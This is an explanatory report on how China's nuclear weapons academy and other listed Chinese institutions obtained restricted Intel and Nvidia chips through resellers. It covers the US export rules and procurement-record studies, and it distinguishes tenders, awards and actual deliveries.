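# How the China Academy of Engineering Physics Obtained Restricted US Chips Through Resellers

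## The academy, the US blacklist and the rules on selling it chips

The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) is the state institution that researches and designs China's nuclear weapons. The United States put it on an export blacklist in 1997, but procurement records show that the academy bought Intel and Nvidia chips from sellers inside China at least a dozen times between 2020 and early 2023. It is hard to tell whether those sales broke US law, because a reseller in Sichuan may be allowed to sell a processor to a local university but need a US licence to sell the same processor to the academy.

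### The academy

The academy dates from 1958, when China was starting to develop nuclear weapons with Soviet help, and was known for decades as the Ninth Academy. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Siegfried Hecker (2026) recounts that Soviet help ended with the Sino-Soviet split and China continued alone, exploding a fission bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. Hecker directed the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997. In 1988 he hosted five of the academy's scientists there, including Yu Min, whom he calls the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb.

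The academy's main site is at Mianyang in Sichuan province. *Mianyang / Zitong*, a facility guide from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the academy as the primary design laboratory for Chinese nuclear weapons. Institutes around the site work on fluid physics, explosives, electronics, materials and other fields. The institute most relevant to the chip purchases is the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, which according to Hecker handles the theory, modelling and simulation of warheads. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and without nuclear test explosions the academy has to rely more on computer simulation.

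### The Entity List

The US blacklist, called the Entity List, names foreign organisations that may not receive specified US-controlled goods without a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces controls on civilian and dual-use exports, now keeps the list. Its predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, created the list in February 1997 and added the academy on 30 June in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997). The same notice added Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories, Israel's Dimona centre and Pakistan's Khan Research Laboratory. In a fact sheet, the bureau said it listed such organisations because goods sent to them might end up in weapons programmes.

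From the start, the academy's entry has covered "all items subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations), which includes nearly everything made in the United States. Supplying the academy with an American-made office printer requires a licence, just as supplying it with a processor does.

Until June 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered applications for that licence case by case. That month, its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) moved the academy to a "presumption of denial", under which BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. The same rule added ten more organisations to the list because they had procured US goods and, BIS found, were owned by, operated by or directly affiliated with the academy. In July 2026, the academy's entry in *Part 744—Control Policy* of the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition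 of the regulations, still had the same scope and licensing policy.

A distributor whose software compares customers' names with the list can easily miss an institute that belongs to the academy, even though the academy's entry covers the institute whatever it calls itself. The entry has 17 aliases, nearly all of which were already in the 1997 notice, and the ten organisations added in 2020 have 13 more aliases between them. All 17 of the academy's aliases are in English, but the academy buys in Chinese. BIS also gives its main name as the "Chinese Academy", while the institution calls itself the "China Academy" in English.

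An entry on the list does not automatically cover a subsidiary that is a separate legal entity. The ten additions in 2020 suggest that BIS was worried about such companies. Three have "trade" or "trading" in their names, and four give an address at 64 Mianshan Road in Mianyang, which the same rule added to the academy's entry. An exporter who checked the list for China Jiuyuan Trading Corporation before June 2020 would not have found it.

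In September 2025, BIS tried to address this with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically applied the same restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed entities (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, the restrictions do not cover a subsidiary of the academy unless BIS lists it by name. Even if the rule were in force, it would not cover independent resellers, because the academy does not own them.

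### General-market and country-controlled chips

US export rules distinguish between two kinds of chip. Sellers may lawfully supply general-market chips, such as ordinary Intel server processors and most Nvidia gaming cards, to ordinary buyers in China. These chips are restricted only when the buyer is a listed entity or the use is forbidden, such as weapons work. A country-controlled chip needs a US licence to reach any buyer in China. If the academy holds a general-market chip, the breach probably happened at the last sale. If it holds a country-controlled chip that no one had a licence to send, the breach happened earlier, before or at the Chinese border.

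Chips have moved from the first class to the second over time, so the date of a sale matters as much as the model number. Until August 2022 Nvidia's A100, then its leading data-centre processor for AI, was a general-market chip. On 26 August the US government told Nvidia that the A100 and its successor, the H100, now needed a licence for China. In October BIS made this a general rule, covering any chip that met two thresholds. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its processing power, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. The A100 met both thresholds, since it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second and performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992.

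Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections, which were general-market chips for about a year. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added one based on processing power per unit of chip area. The new test covered the A800, the H800 and a gaming card, the RTX 4090. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20 for China, and in April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for that chip too.

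Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered licence applications for Nvidia's more powerful H200 case by case, where it had previously presumed denial. Exporting the chip to China still requires a licence. If the buyer is also on the Entity List, BIS applies both the policy for the chip and the policy for the buyer, and under its guidance it must deny the application if either policy requires it. An application to send H200s to the academy would therefore still face the presumption of denial that applies to the academy.

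### The last sale

Suppose Intel ships a general-market processor from the United States to a distributor in Shanghai, who sells it to a reseller in Chengdu. Neither company expects to supply the academy, and no one needs a licence. Months later, the reseller wins a contract to supply the academy. US export rules still apply to that sale, even though the chip stays in China and both parties are Chinese. The sale counts as a "transfer (in-country)", meaning a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. Under the eCFR text, such a transfer needs a licence whenever a listed entity is a party to the transaction as purchaser, consignee or end user. On paper, the reseller should therefore apply to the US government for a licence before supplying the academy.

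What a seller must know to be liable depends on the rule and on whether the case is civil or criminal. The wording of section 744.11, which gives the Entity List its force, does not require knowledge, and BIS can generally bring civil cases without proving intent. However, section 744.11 operates through a broader prohibition, General Prohibition Five, which does contain the word "knowingly". Criminal cases require proof that the seller acted wilfully.

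Little of this matters for the firm that signs the contract with the academy, because it knows who its customer is. It might claim ignorance of the Entity List, which could help against a criminal charge but is a weak defense against a civil one.

The knowledge standard matters much more for companies further up the chain. Part 772 of the regulations defines knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen, and allows BIS to infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids learning them. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to sell or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Intel is therefore not liable merely because one of its chips turned up in Mianyang three sales later. A distributor who keeps supplying a reseller after learning that the reseller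 supplies the academy faces a much greater risk of liability. The least settled part of the standard is how much the law expects a seller to ask about where its chips are going.

A second prohibition applies to the academy because of how it might use the chips. Section 744.2 forbids anyone to transfer an item subject to the EAR while knowing that it will be used, directly or indirectly, in research on or the design of a nuclear explosive device. This would cover a sale through an unlisted front company if the seller knew what the chip was for. But the academy also works on lasers and arms control, so proof that it bought a processor does not prove that the seller knew the processor would run weapons codes. Under the Entity List, BIS does not have to prove that the seller knew this, because the buyer's identity is enough.

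### Chips made in Taiwan

All of these restrictions on goods share a condition that is easy to pass over: the item must be subject to the EAR in the first place. A processor that Intel makes in the United States meets the condition and goes on meeting it through every resale abroad. Nvidia is a harder case. It designs its chips in California, but contract manufacturers in Asia make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan and, for many gaming cards of the 2020 generation, Samsung in South Korea. (Intel also has plants in Ireland and Israel, so its brand does not settle the question either.)

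A foreign-made chip, even one designed in the United States, comes under the EAR only if it meets one of three conditions. The first is that it is in the United States or passes through on its way to the buyer. The second is that US parts that would themselves need a licence for China make up more than 25 percent of its value, which is unlikely for an ordinary processor. The third is that a foreign direct product rule covers it. These rules, in section 734.9, extend US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with US technology or in plants that depend on US equipment. Practically every advanced chip plant depends on US equipment, so what matters is which goods and buyers each rule covers.

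In 2020 and 2021, none of these rules covered ordinary processors destined for the academy. The long-standing rule applied only to products in the national-security categories of the control list, which did not include general-market chips. In 2020, BIS introduced a much wider rule for Huawei and its affiliates.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added three further rules in October 2022. The first covers country-controlled chips bound for China, wherever they are made. The second covers a broad range of chips, including general-market ones, when the seller knows they are for a Chinese supercomputer with a capacity of 100 petaflops (a hundred million billion calculations a second) or more within 41,600 cubic feet. The third applies to buyers whose entries on the Entity List are marked with a "footnote 4". For these buyers, BIS explained in a later rule, "items subject to the EAR"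 (the Export Administration Regulations) also includes certain foreign-produced items.

The entry for the academy, which designs China's warheads, cites only section 744.11 and has no footnote 4. In the eCFR text, that footnote appears in the entries for the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin and for the National University of Defense Technology, all dating from October 2022.

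Whether a chip sold to the academy from 2020 to 2022 needed a US licence therefore depends on where it was made and how it reached China. Selling the academy a US-made Intel processor required a licence, as did selling it an Nvidia card that had passed through the United States on its way to China. If a general-market card went straight from an Asian factory to a Chinese distributor, the academy's listing alone probably did not make the resale unlawful. This was also true of the A100 until the autumn of 2022. A brand and model number don't show where a chip was made or how it travelled, so an Nvidia chip's appearance in the academy's records does not by itself establish a breach of the export rules.

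Section 744.6 restricts the support that US citizens and companies, including Nvidia, may give to nuclear weapons work abroad, and it can apply even when the goods are outside the EAR. It does not bind an independent Chinese reseller, because the reseller is not a US person.

The place of manufacture no longer matters for country-controlled chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule mainly about overseas data centres, restates that advanced AI chips already need a licence for export, reexport or in-country transfer to companies headquartered in Macau or in Group D:5, the set of countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this group includes China and Hong Kong. The rules on general-market chips made abroad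 have not changed since October 2022. BIS could control far more of these chips by adding a footnote 4 to the academy's entry, as it did for the defence university.

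## What the academy's tenders and research papers show

Most of the public evidence that US chips reached the academy comes from one Wall Street Journal investigation by Liza Lin and Dan Strumpf, published on 29 January 2023. They reported that the academy had obtained chips from US companies, including Intel and Nvidia, at least a dozen times since 2020. They worked from the academy's procurement notices and from published papers in which its researchers named the computers they had used.

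A tender gives a date and a quantity, and an award notice adds the winning supplier, but neither shows that the goods arrived. A paper is good evidence that someone ran a calculation on a particular chip, though it rarely identifies the seller or the date of sale. No one appears to have matched a particular purchase to a particular paper.

### The purchases

Most of the chips the Journal found came from the 7 to 14 nanometre generations. The figures label successive manufacturing processes, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. Chinese factories were still struggling to mass-produce chips in this range in early 2023, so the academy would have had trouble finding domestic equivalents. However, none of the chips the Journal found had gone on sale in the previous two years.

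The academy bought some of the chips inside complete computing systems. Many went to its laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, which calculates how liquids and gases move. Weapons designers need these methods because metal flows like a liquid under the pressure of a nuclear explosion. Aircraft designers and weather forecasters use them too, so we can't tell from the laboratory's field what any one machine was for.

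### The November 2020 tender

The academy's attempt to buy chips that is described in most detail dates from November 2020, five months after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a presumption of denial for licences to export to the academy. The academy wanted computing systems with 60 Intel processors and 49 Nvidia chips, four of them V100s. Accounts of the Journal's report differ on whether it got them. Joselgina, in *Chinese Nuclear Weapons Research Institute Procures US Semiconductors Despite Export Controls*, writes that the academy "procured" the chips, while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban* refers to procurement tenders, which are requests for bids. The second description is safer, because a tender doesn't show that the academy received the chips.

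The V100 was Nvidia's leading data-centre processor from 2017 until the A100 replaced it in 2020. It suits physics simulation because it is fast at 64-bit arithmetic, which researchers use to stop small rounding errors from building up over millions of steps. One V100 performs about 7 trillion such operations a second, so four perform about 28 trillion, which would serve a research group well. The supercomputer rule that BIS introduced in 2022 starts at 100 petaflops, or 100,000 trillion operations a second, which is more than 3,500 times as much.

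The V100 was also a general-market chip. It performs at most 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 125 by the bit length of 16 gives 2,000, well below the threshold of 4,800 that BIS adopted in October 2022.

Only the last step in the academy's chip supply chain is documented. The earlier steps are inferred from how Nvidia and other chipmakers usually sell in China.

Nvidia would first have sold the cards to a distributor. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* describes a network of partner firms through which Nvidia sells its less advanced hardware in China. Some are distributors, some build servers, and the largest group is "solution providers", which mostly resell Nvidia products with services added. Nvidia would have known which distributor it was supplying, but it would have had little chance of knowing that four particular cards would end up with the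 academy. The cards may have left the factory before the academy issued its tender.

The distributor would then have sold to a reseller. It could have asked who the reseller's customers were, and the maker could have required it to ask. One Nvidia partner, Shandong Yiran, told The Wire China in 2026 that it had signed agreements with Nvidia and did not sell Nvidia products to customers on the US ban list. But there is no public evidence that the academy's suppliers in 2020 were Nvidia partners or had signed similar agreements.

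The reseller may then have sold the chips to the firm that won the contract, or it may have been that firm. A separate reseller would have learned of the academy only if the winning firm mentioned its customer or the reseller asked. The chips could also have passed through several traders at this stage, each knowing only the buyer it sold to.

There are documents only for the final sale, from the winning bidder to the academy. The Journal found that the academy bought from resellers in China, and a firm that answers the academy's tender knows who its customer is. However, The Wire China cautions that, in Chinese procurement records in general, an award identifies the winning bidder but does not show that the goods arrived.

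The tender also does not show where the chips were made or how they entered China, and the legality of the final sale depends on both. Joselgina writes that the purchases violated US export controls, but the documents cannot establish that. TSMC made the V100 in Taiwan, so the Entity List may not have covered the last sale of the four cards. The case for a breach is stronger for the 60 Intel processors because Intel makes many of its processors in the United States, but the published details do not identify the factory that made these.

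### Taobao and shell companies

The academy's known purchases went through tenders and resellers. The Journal also reported that versions of these chips were on sale on Taobao, the Chinese online marketplace, which illustrates how easily anyone in China could get them. Some retellings say the academy itself bought chips there, but the Journal did not report that. One of the resellers may have bought its stock on Taobao, but there is no evidence that any did.

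A second error is in The Register's *China shops around US bans to power its nuclear weapons research program* (2023), which attributes to the Journal a finding that the academy had "likely used back channels and shell companies". The Journal's article mentioned shell companies only in an expert's general remark about how restricted buyers get goods. The firms that filled the academy's tenders were mostly small Chinese ones, and a small firm is not a shell company if it has a real computer business.

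These firms answered the academy's own tenders, unlike shell companies, which hide the buyer from its suppliers. The academy did not need a front to buy a server from a local dealer.

TweakTown's *Chinese nuclear weapon research facilities are running Intel and NVIDIA hardware* wrongly states that hardware from both companies has been on an export blocklist since 1997. The United States listed the academy that year, not the hardware, and Intel and Nvidia continued to sell lawfully to other customers in China.

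### The research papers

The Journal also found at least 34 papers from the previous decade in which the academy's researchers mentioned using US chips. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven of them described work relevant to maintaining a nuclear stockpile. Six of the seven were about inertial confinement fusion. According to NTD's *Nuclear Lab in China Procured US Chips Despite Ban* (2023), the researchers discussed using the chips to improve how fusion devices operate.

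In inertial confinement fusion, powerful lasers compress and heat a small amount of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei fuse. A hydrogen bomb also compresses and heats fusion fuel, but on a much larger scale and with a fission explosion instead of lasers. Laser experiments therefore let weapons scientists measure how matter behaves under some of the conditions inside a warhead. They can use the measurements to check and correct their computer codes.

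The academy needs these codes because it can no longer explode a warhead to find out whether it still works. As warheads age, their materials change and engineers replace parts, so scientists have to calculate whether the changes affect the explosion. American laboratories are in the same position. NNSA, the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads, calls high-performance computing the "bedrock" of the programme that models them without underground tests. Mission, a new American supercomputer, will use data from tests conducted before the 1992 US moratorium, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

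But fusion research also has civilian uses. In Laser Focus World's *Laboratory for Laser Energetics targets inertial confinement fusion*, the physicist Valeri Goncharov gives two purposes for the energy released, research for the US stockpile programme and carbon-free power plants. Chinese weapons scientists publish openly in the field. *Experimental confirmation of driving pressure boosting and smoothing for hybrid-drive inertial fusion* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on a 100-kilojoule laser by a team that includes scientists from Peking University and the academy's Laser Fusion Research Center and Beijing institute. Zhu Shao-Ping of the Beijing institute also co-wrote *A brief introduction to laser fusion*, which was prompted by the American ignition result of December 2022.

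The experts were therefore judging where the knowledge in the seven papers could be useful. Showing that an Nvidia card had improved a Chinese warhead would require knowing which code ran on the card and what the designers did with the result, and the academy does not publish that information. Joint authorship is another difficulty, because a computer named in a paper may belong to a partner university that could lawfully own it.

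One paper names two consumer parts in its researchers' computer, a six-core Intel i7-7800X desktop processor and an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti gaming card. Both went on sale in 2017, twenty years after the United States listed the academy, so the computer cannot predate the ban.

The distinction between gaming and professional cards is partly commercial. The Register points out that the GTX 1080 Ti uses the same chip as the Tesla P40, a data-centre card, but differs in memory, speed and the number of active processing units. The gaming card is a poor choice for modelling explosions because it processes 64-bit numbers at only one thirty-second of its speed on 32-bit numbers. It is much better suited to machine learning and image processing.

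Chips on general sale can be useful for weapons work. NNSA has chosen Intel's commercial Xeon processors for computers at all three US weapons laboratories. How useful such chips are depends on how many an institution can connect and what software it has.

The academy could also use US chips that it did not own. NTD reports that the academy's Beijing institute, the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, acknowledged in 2017 that Intel chips had played a critical role in the supercomputer Tianhe-2. NTD also reports that China used the machine for calculations related to nuclear explosions. The United States had put the Guangzhou centre that houses Tianhe-2 on the Entity List in 2015, after learning of its use in what The Register quotes as "nuclear activities". Tianhe-2 contained tens of thousands of Intel processors, compared with 60 in the November 2020 tender. Access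 to a shared supercomputer may have mattered far more for the academy's largest calculations than anything it bought from a reseller.

### Nvidia's and Intel's replies

Nvidia told the Journal that the chips were all-purpose graphics products of the kind found in millions of personal computers. The company argued that it is difficult to trace every component when so many computers are sold each year. This explanation is reasonable for the GTX 1080 Ti and the GeForce RTX cards that also appear in the academy's records, because Nvidia has no practical way of tracking a gaming card once a shop has sold it.

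Nvidia's description fits the V100 poorly, because the company made that card for data centres rather than for ordinary home computers. A maker sells fewer data-centre cards, to a narrower set of customers, and can ask more about where they are going. Still, four cards are few enough that a dealer could have had them in stock or bought them second-hand. The tender shows that the academy wanted a chip outside Nvidia's description, but it does not show that Nvidia knew about the order.

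Intel said it complies with US export restrictions, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. That may well be true even if all 60 processors reached the academy, since the breach could have occurred in a later resale. Intel did not say in its reply how much it required its distributors to find out about their customers.

### Evidence since 2023

The Journal's investigation still appears to be the only detailed public account of US chip purchases based on the academy's tenders. The most likely source of new evidence was a June 2026 study by WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records. The study covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*, drawing on the New York Times, reports that some military units seeking Nvidia hardware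 were "focused on nuclear explosive simulations".

WireScreen's press release, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and its public summary by Costello, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), do not name the academy. The press release lists several branches of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and names two institutions on the Entity List, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology and the National University of Defense Technology.

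The description "military unit" does not obviously fit the academy either. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #16* (2026) explains that PLA units carry out China's nuclear testing work at Lop Nur, while the academy leads the science. The nuclear simulation units could belong to the PLA's testing organisation, or the phrase could refer loosely to the academy. The study does not name the buyer, so it does not add a purchase to the dozen that the Journal found.

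The academy may have kept buying despite the lack of later records. Official Chinese procurement data sometimes conceals the purchaser's name, which The Wire China takes as a general sign of a sensitive, state-controlled organisation. The academy has an obvious reason to hide its name because it designs nuclear weapons, particularly after a newspaper reported on its purchases.

Some evidence suggests that the academy wants to run its larger calculations on Chinese machines. It jointly sponsors a national security research fund, and the first topic in the fund's 2024 call for proposals, the National Natural Science Foundation of China's *2024年度NSAF联合基金项目指南*, is faster ways to simulate particle transport (the movement of neutrons and other particles through matter) on Chinese-made supercomputers. The call describes existing methods as hard to divide among the many processors of such machines,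 and offers grants averaging about 2.6 million yuan over four years. The academy was evidently still working on the software it needed to use domestic supercomputers well. The topic does not cover the desktop computers and small servers in which US chips have been found, and a local reseller could still supply those.

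## What larger sets of procurement records show about Chinese resellers

The academy openly advertised for US chips and bought them in small numbers from Chinese dealers. Studies of larger sets of Chinese procurement records have found military units, universities and state institutes doing much the same as recently as October 2026. The main difference is that the chips publicly identified in the academy's records were general-market models, while the later studies mostly looked for models subject to export controls for China as a whole, such as the A100 and H100.

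Chinese military buyers were using resellers to get US-designed AI chips before the United States restricted those chips in October 2022. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified seven Chinese companies that military buyers had selected to supply them. None was on the Entity List, and CSET judged that probably none of the chips had needed an export licence. The buying continued after the controls took effect. In 2024 C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for the New York Times and found 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips, some of them on the Entity List. Reuters reported the same year that Chinese institutions had obtained restricted chips inside Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte servers.

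### Requests, awards and deliveries

WireScreen published the largest recent study in June 2026. Of its 3,800 military and government records, more than 540 name a particular accelerator, a chip for AI or other heavy calculation. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that military units sought Nvidia chips, by name or by specification, more than 500 times.

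Some of the A100 records, and all 70 of the A800 records, date from before the United States restricted those chips, so the 500 records do not represent 500 breaches of US law. They do not necessarily represent 500 purchases either. Some are awards, in which a supplier agreed to deliver on the military's terms, but none documents the final delivery. Some requests failed. The New York Times reports that the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology had to advertise some of its unfilled requests again in another form, so the same need can appear in the data more than once.

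C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, published in July 2026, covers universities and research institutes over a much shorter period, from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It counts at least 56 restricted chips worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about 213,000 yuan each, and describes them all as procured. However, one of its four published examples, Shanghai Maritime University's order for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, was a tender that did not yet have a winner. If those 12 chips are among the 56, the number actually bought is smaller. The count may also be too low, because it includes only chips that the documents mention explicitly, as C4ADS (2026) notes in a longer September report.

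The most recent purchases appear in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. One shows that on 21 October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an named Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology as the supplier of two H200s for its management school, at a price of 874,700 yuan ($123,000). Reuters could find no contact details for the supplier. The university does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites and has been on the Entity List since 2001. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on H200s in January 2026, but the new policy excludes transactions involving the university.

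The other outright chip purchases in the Reuters review were about as small:

| Buyer (2026) | Chips | Total price (yuan) | Price per chip (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200 | 874,700 | 437,350 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100 | 769,800 | 256,600 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800 | 489,000 | 122,250 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100 | 344,000 | 86,000 |
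| A public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100 | 484,800 | 80,800 |

The two A100 orders came from different cities, but their prices per chip are within 7 percent of each other. This suggests that banned chips have a rough going rate in China, though two orders are weak evidence.

Reuters writes that the universities "bought" these chips, but EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) notes that the Xi'an notice does not confirm that the cards arrived or show where they came from. An award is still much better evidence than a request because, according to Baptista, Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce it as the winner.

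CNN reported in November 2026 that at least six listed universities had recorded purchases of restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them in the previous few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). In June, Bloomberg had also identified six listed universities, among more than 25 military-linked institutions that were using or seeking older Nvidia chips. The two groups of six may overlap, but the counts measure different things. Bloomberg's records went back to 2011, before these controls existed, and its review found no evidence of export violations.

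The best evidence that chips arrived comes from their users. Reuters' December 2025 article *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* describes a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University who advertises that his laboratory owns eight H200s. It also cites a paper in which researchers from a state-backed laboratory and three universities trained a model on four H200s. Bloomberg found that several listed institutions state on their websites that they use older Nvidia chips. Like the academy's papers, these statements show that someone had access to the chips but don't identify the seller.

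### Two classes of chip in one order

A small order from Jinan shows how hard it can be to tell from a record whether anyone broke the rules. On 17 June 2026 the city's national supercomputing centre, which the United States put on the Entity List in 2021, announced the winner of a contract for AI workstations and graphics cards. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) identifies the winner as Qiyuan Jiasu, a Tianjin company, and the price as 148,500 yuan (about $22,000). The notice lists two products, "RTX5090" and "DGXSPark", and gives the quantity only as "one batch".

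The DGX Spark is a desktop AI computer that Nvidia offers to ordinary buyers in China through its Chinese website. The RTX 5090 is a gaming card whose standard version needs a licence for export to China. Nvidia has also made two versions for the Chinese market, the 5090 D and 5090 D v2, and it is unclear from the notice which version the centre ordered. If it was a Chinese version, the order may have contained only general-market goods, and any breach occurred when the Tianjin firm sold them to a listed buyer. If it was the standard card, someone probably broke the rules earlier, in getting it into China.

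Radio Free Asia concludes that the centre's listing bars it from buying either product. This is certainly true of goods made in the United States, but for goods made in Asia it depends on whether the centre's entry carries a footnote 4.

### The sellers

Many of the sellers are regional firms with no authorisation from Nvidia, as C4ADS found in the university contracts it examined. Authorisation is a commercial arrangement and does not affect whether a sale is legal. It gives Nvidia some influence, because the company can set conditions for authorised resellers and stop supplying those that ignore them. Nvidia has no such influence over a dealer who buys from another trader.

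Some unauthorised sellers belong to large companies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to Unigroup Guoxin. C4ADS reports that Unigroup Guoxin was not an authorised Nvidia distributor and that it belonged to Tsinghua Unigroup, a large state-linked technology group. The biggest contract in the military data also went to an established company, Digital China, a distributor listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. The National University of Defense Technology awarded it 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 servers.

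WireScreen examined 20 procurements in detail and found 374 firms connected with them. Some had a single employee, and their only business was bidding for contracts from one listed buyer. Others switched from food trading to distributing graphics chips in a day, or changed owners in step with the buyer's purchasing cycle. WireScreen classes some of these suppliers as shell companies. There is no evidence of shell companies in the academy's own purchases.

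Some authorised resellers have also won contracts from listed buyers. In July 2026 The Wire China compared procurement records with Nvidia's list of more than 120 Chinese partners and found that at least 23 partners had won bids since 2022 to supply listed institutions or other military-linked buyers. Amax Information Technologies, a partner in Suzhou, won more than 7 million yuan of server contracts from four listed universities, including one for servers whose chips matched Nvidia's specifications.

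But the records do not show that every one of these contracts involved Nvidia products, and some Nvidia products may lawfully go to a listed university. Nvidia replied that any company can join its network and that joining "does not mean they receive products from us". That is a fair point about the less active partners, but it is less convincing for Sitonholy, a Tianjin company that was an Nvidia "elite partner" in 2022, when it won a 780,000 yuan contract to supply data-processing accelerators to a unit of the military's Cyberspace Force. According to The Wire China, the records do not show whether Sitonholy delivered the accelerators. The United States sanctioned the company in 2024, and Nvidia says it has not done business with it for several years.

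### How the chips are sold

Buyers often get restricted chips inside a complete server. *Chinese universities with military links bought Super Micro servers with restricted AI* (Baptista, 2026) identified four universities that had done so in the year to March 2026, though it was unclear how the sellers had obtained the machines. According to Tom's Hardware, Harbin Institute of Technology bought a Super Micro system with eight A100s in July 2025, and Beihang University bought a workstation with four in March 2026. Both universities are listed entities. Selling the chip inside a server adds another manufacturer to the supply chain, which makes Nvidia even less likely to know where the chip ends up.

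Other chips are hard to spot because they are part of large mixed orders. Peking University's health science centre bought an Nvidia network switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server as a single lot. In late 2022, a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing included four Nvidia workstations in a 2.56 million yuan contract for building work, which it awarded to a telecoms design institute in Liaoning. A search of procurement notice titles for computer equipment would have missed that contract.

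Chinese branding makes the chips even harder to find. WireScreen reports that military units often asked for Nvidia accelerators inside a server from Sugon or Inspur, so that the record looked like the purchase of a domestic machine. Both server makers are on the Entity List. The Jinan notice is a minor example, as it lists the brand of both Nvidia products as Yixin, the supplier's own label.

Some sellers seem to keep restricted chips in stock. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) reports that Tsinghua University chose a Nanjing company to supply H800 cards in July 2024, nine months after the United States restricted them. The contract required delivery within ten working days of signing. A dealer could hardly count on smuggling cards in that quickly, so they were probably already in China. Tsinghua has continued to buy chips. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026)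 identifies 54 procurements by the university over seven months, with awards for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s between November 2025 and May 2026.

There is much less evidence about open marketplaces. The Wall Street Journal found chips like the academy's on Taobao in 2023. Reuters has described an underground market for restricted chips that draws on overseas stock and intermediaries in third countries, and Bloomberg found universities trying to buy restricted chips through brokers. No one appears to have traced a particular institution's chips to a listing on an open marketplace.

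### Rented computing

A buyer can also rent chips instead of owning them, sending calculations over a network to servers in a company's data centre. Baptista counted five such contracts signed by Northwestern Polytechnical in 2026. Two of them gave its cybersecurity school seven months' use of a server with eight H200s, for about 441,000 yuan per contract. The management school paid almost the same for a single H200 card.

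The military also rents chips. Its Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera, a commercial computing company, 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) for chip time. WireScreen observes that renting leaves no shipment to stop at a border. The US rules on in-country transfers don't fit rentals well either, because the chip stays where it is and only the customer's data moves. The January 2026 policy requires exporters of H200s to have safeguards against remote use by listed entities, but those conditions cover only chips exported under the policy, not A100s that reached Chinese data centres years ago.

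The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws on CSET's work, found that military units most often sought US computing power by requesting to buy chips directly, rather than by renting. Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers rented computing more than sufficient for training leading AI models and analysing intelligence, but not for uses such as autonomous weapons, which need the chip to be physically present. A nuclear weapons laboratory would presumably also be reluctant to run secret codes on a commercial company's servers, which gives the academy a reason to keep buying small machines of its own.

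### The dispute over quantities

Nvidia argues that purchases on this scale do not matter. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far more than any of the military's requests. He added that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". The company has also called it "silly" to suggest that the Chinese military relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips Nvidia makes).

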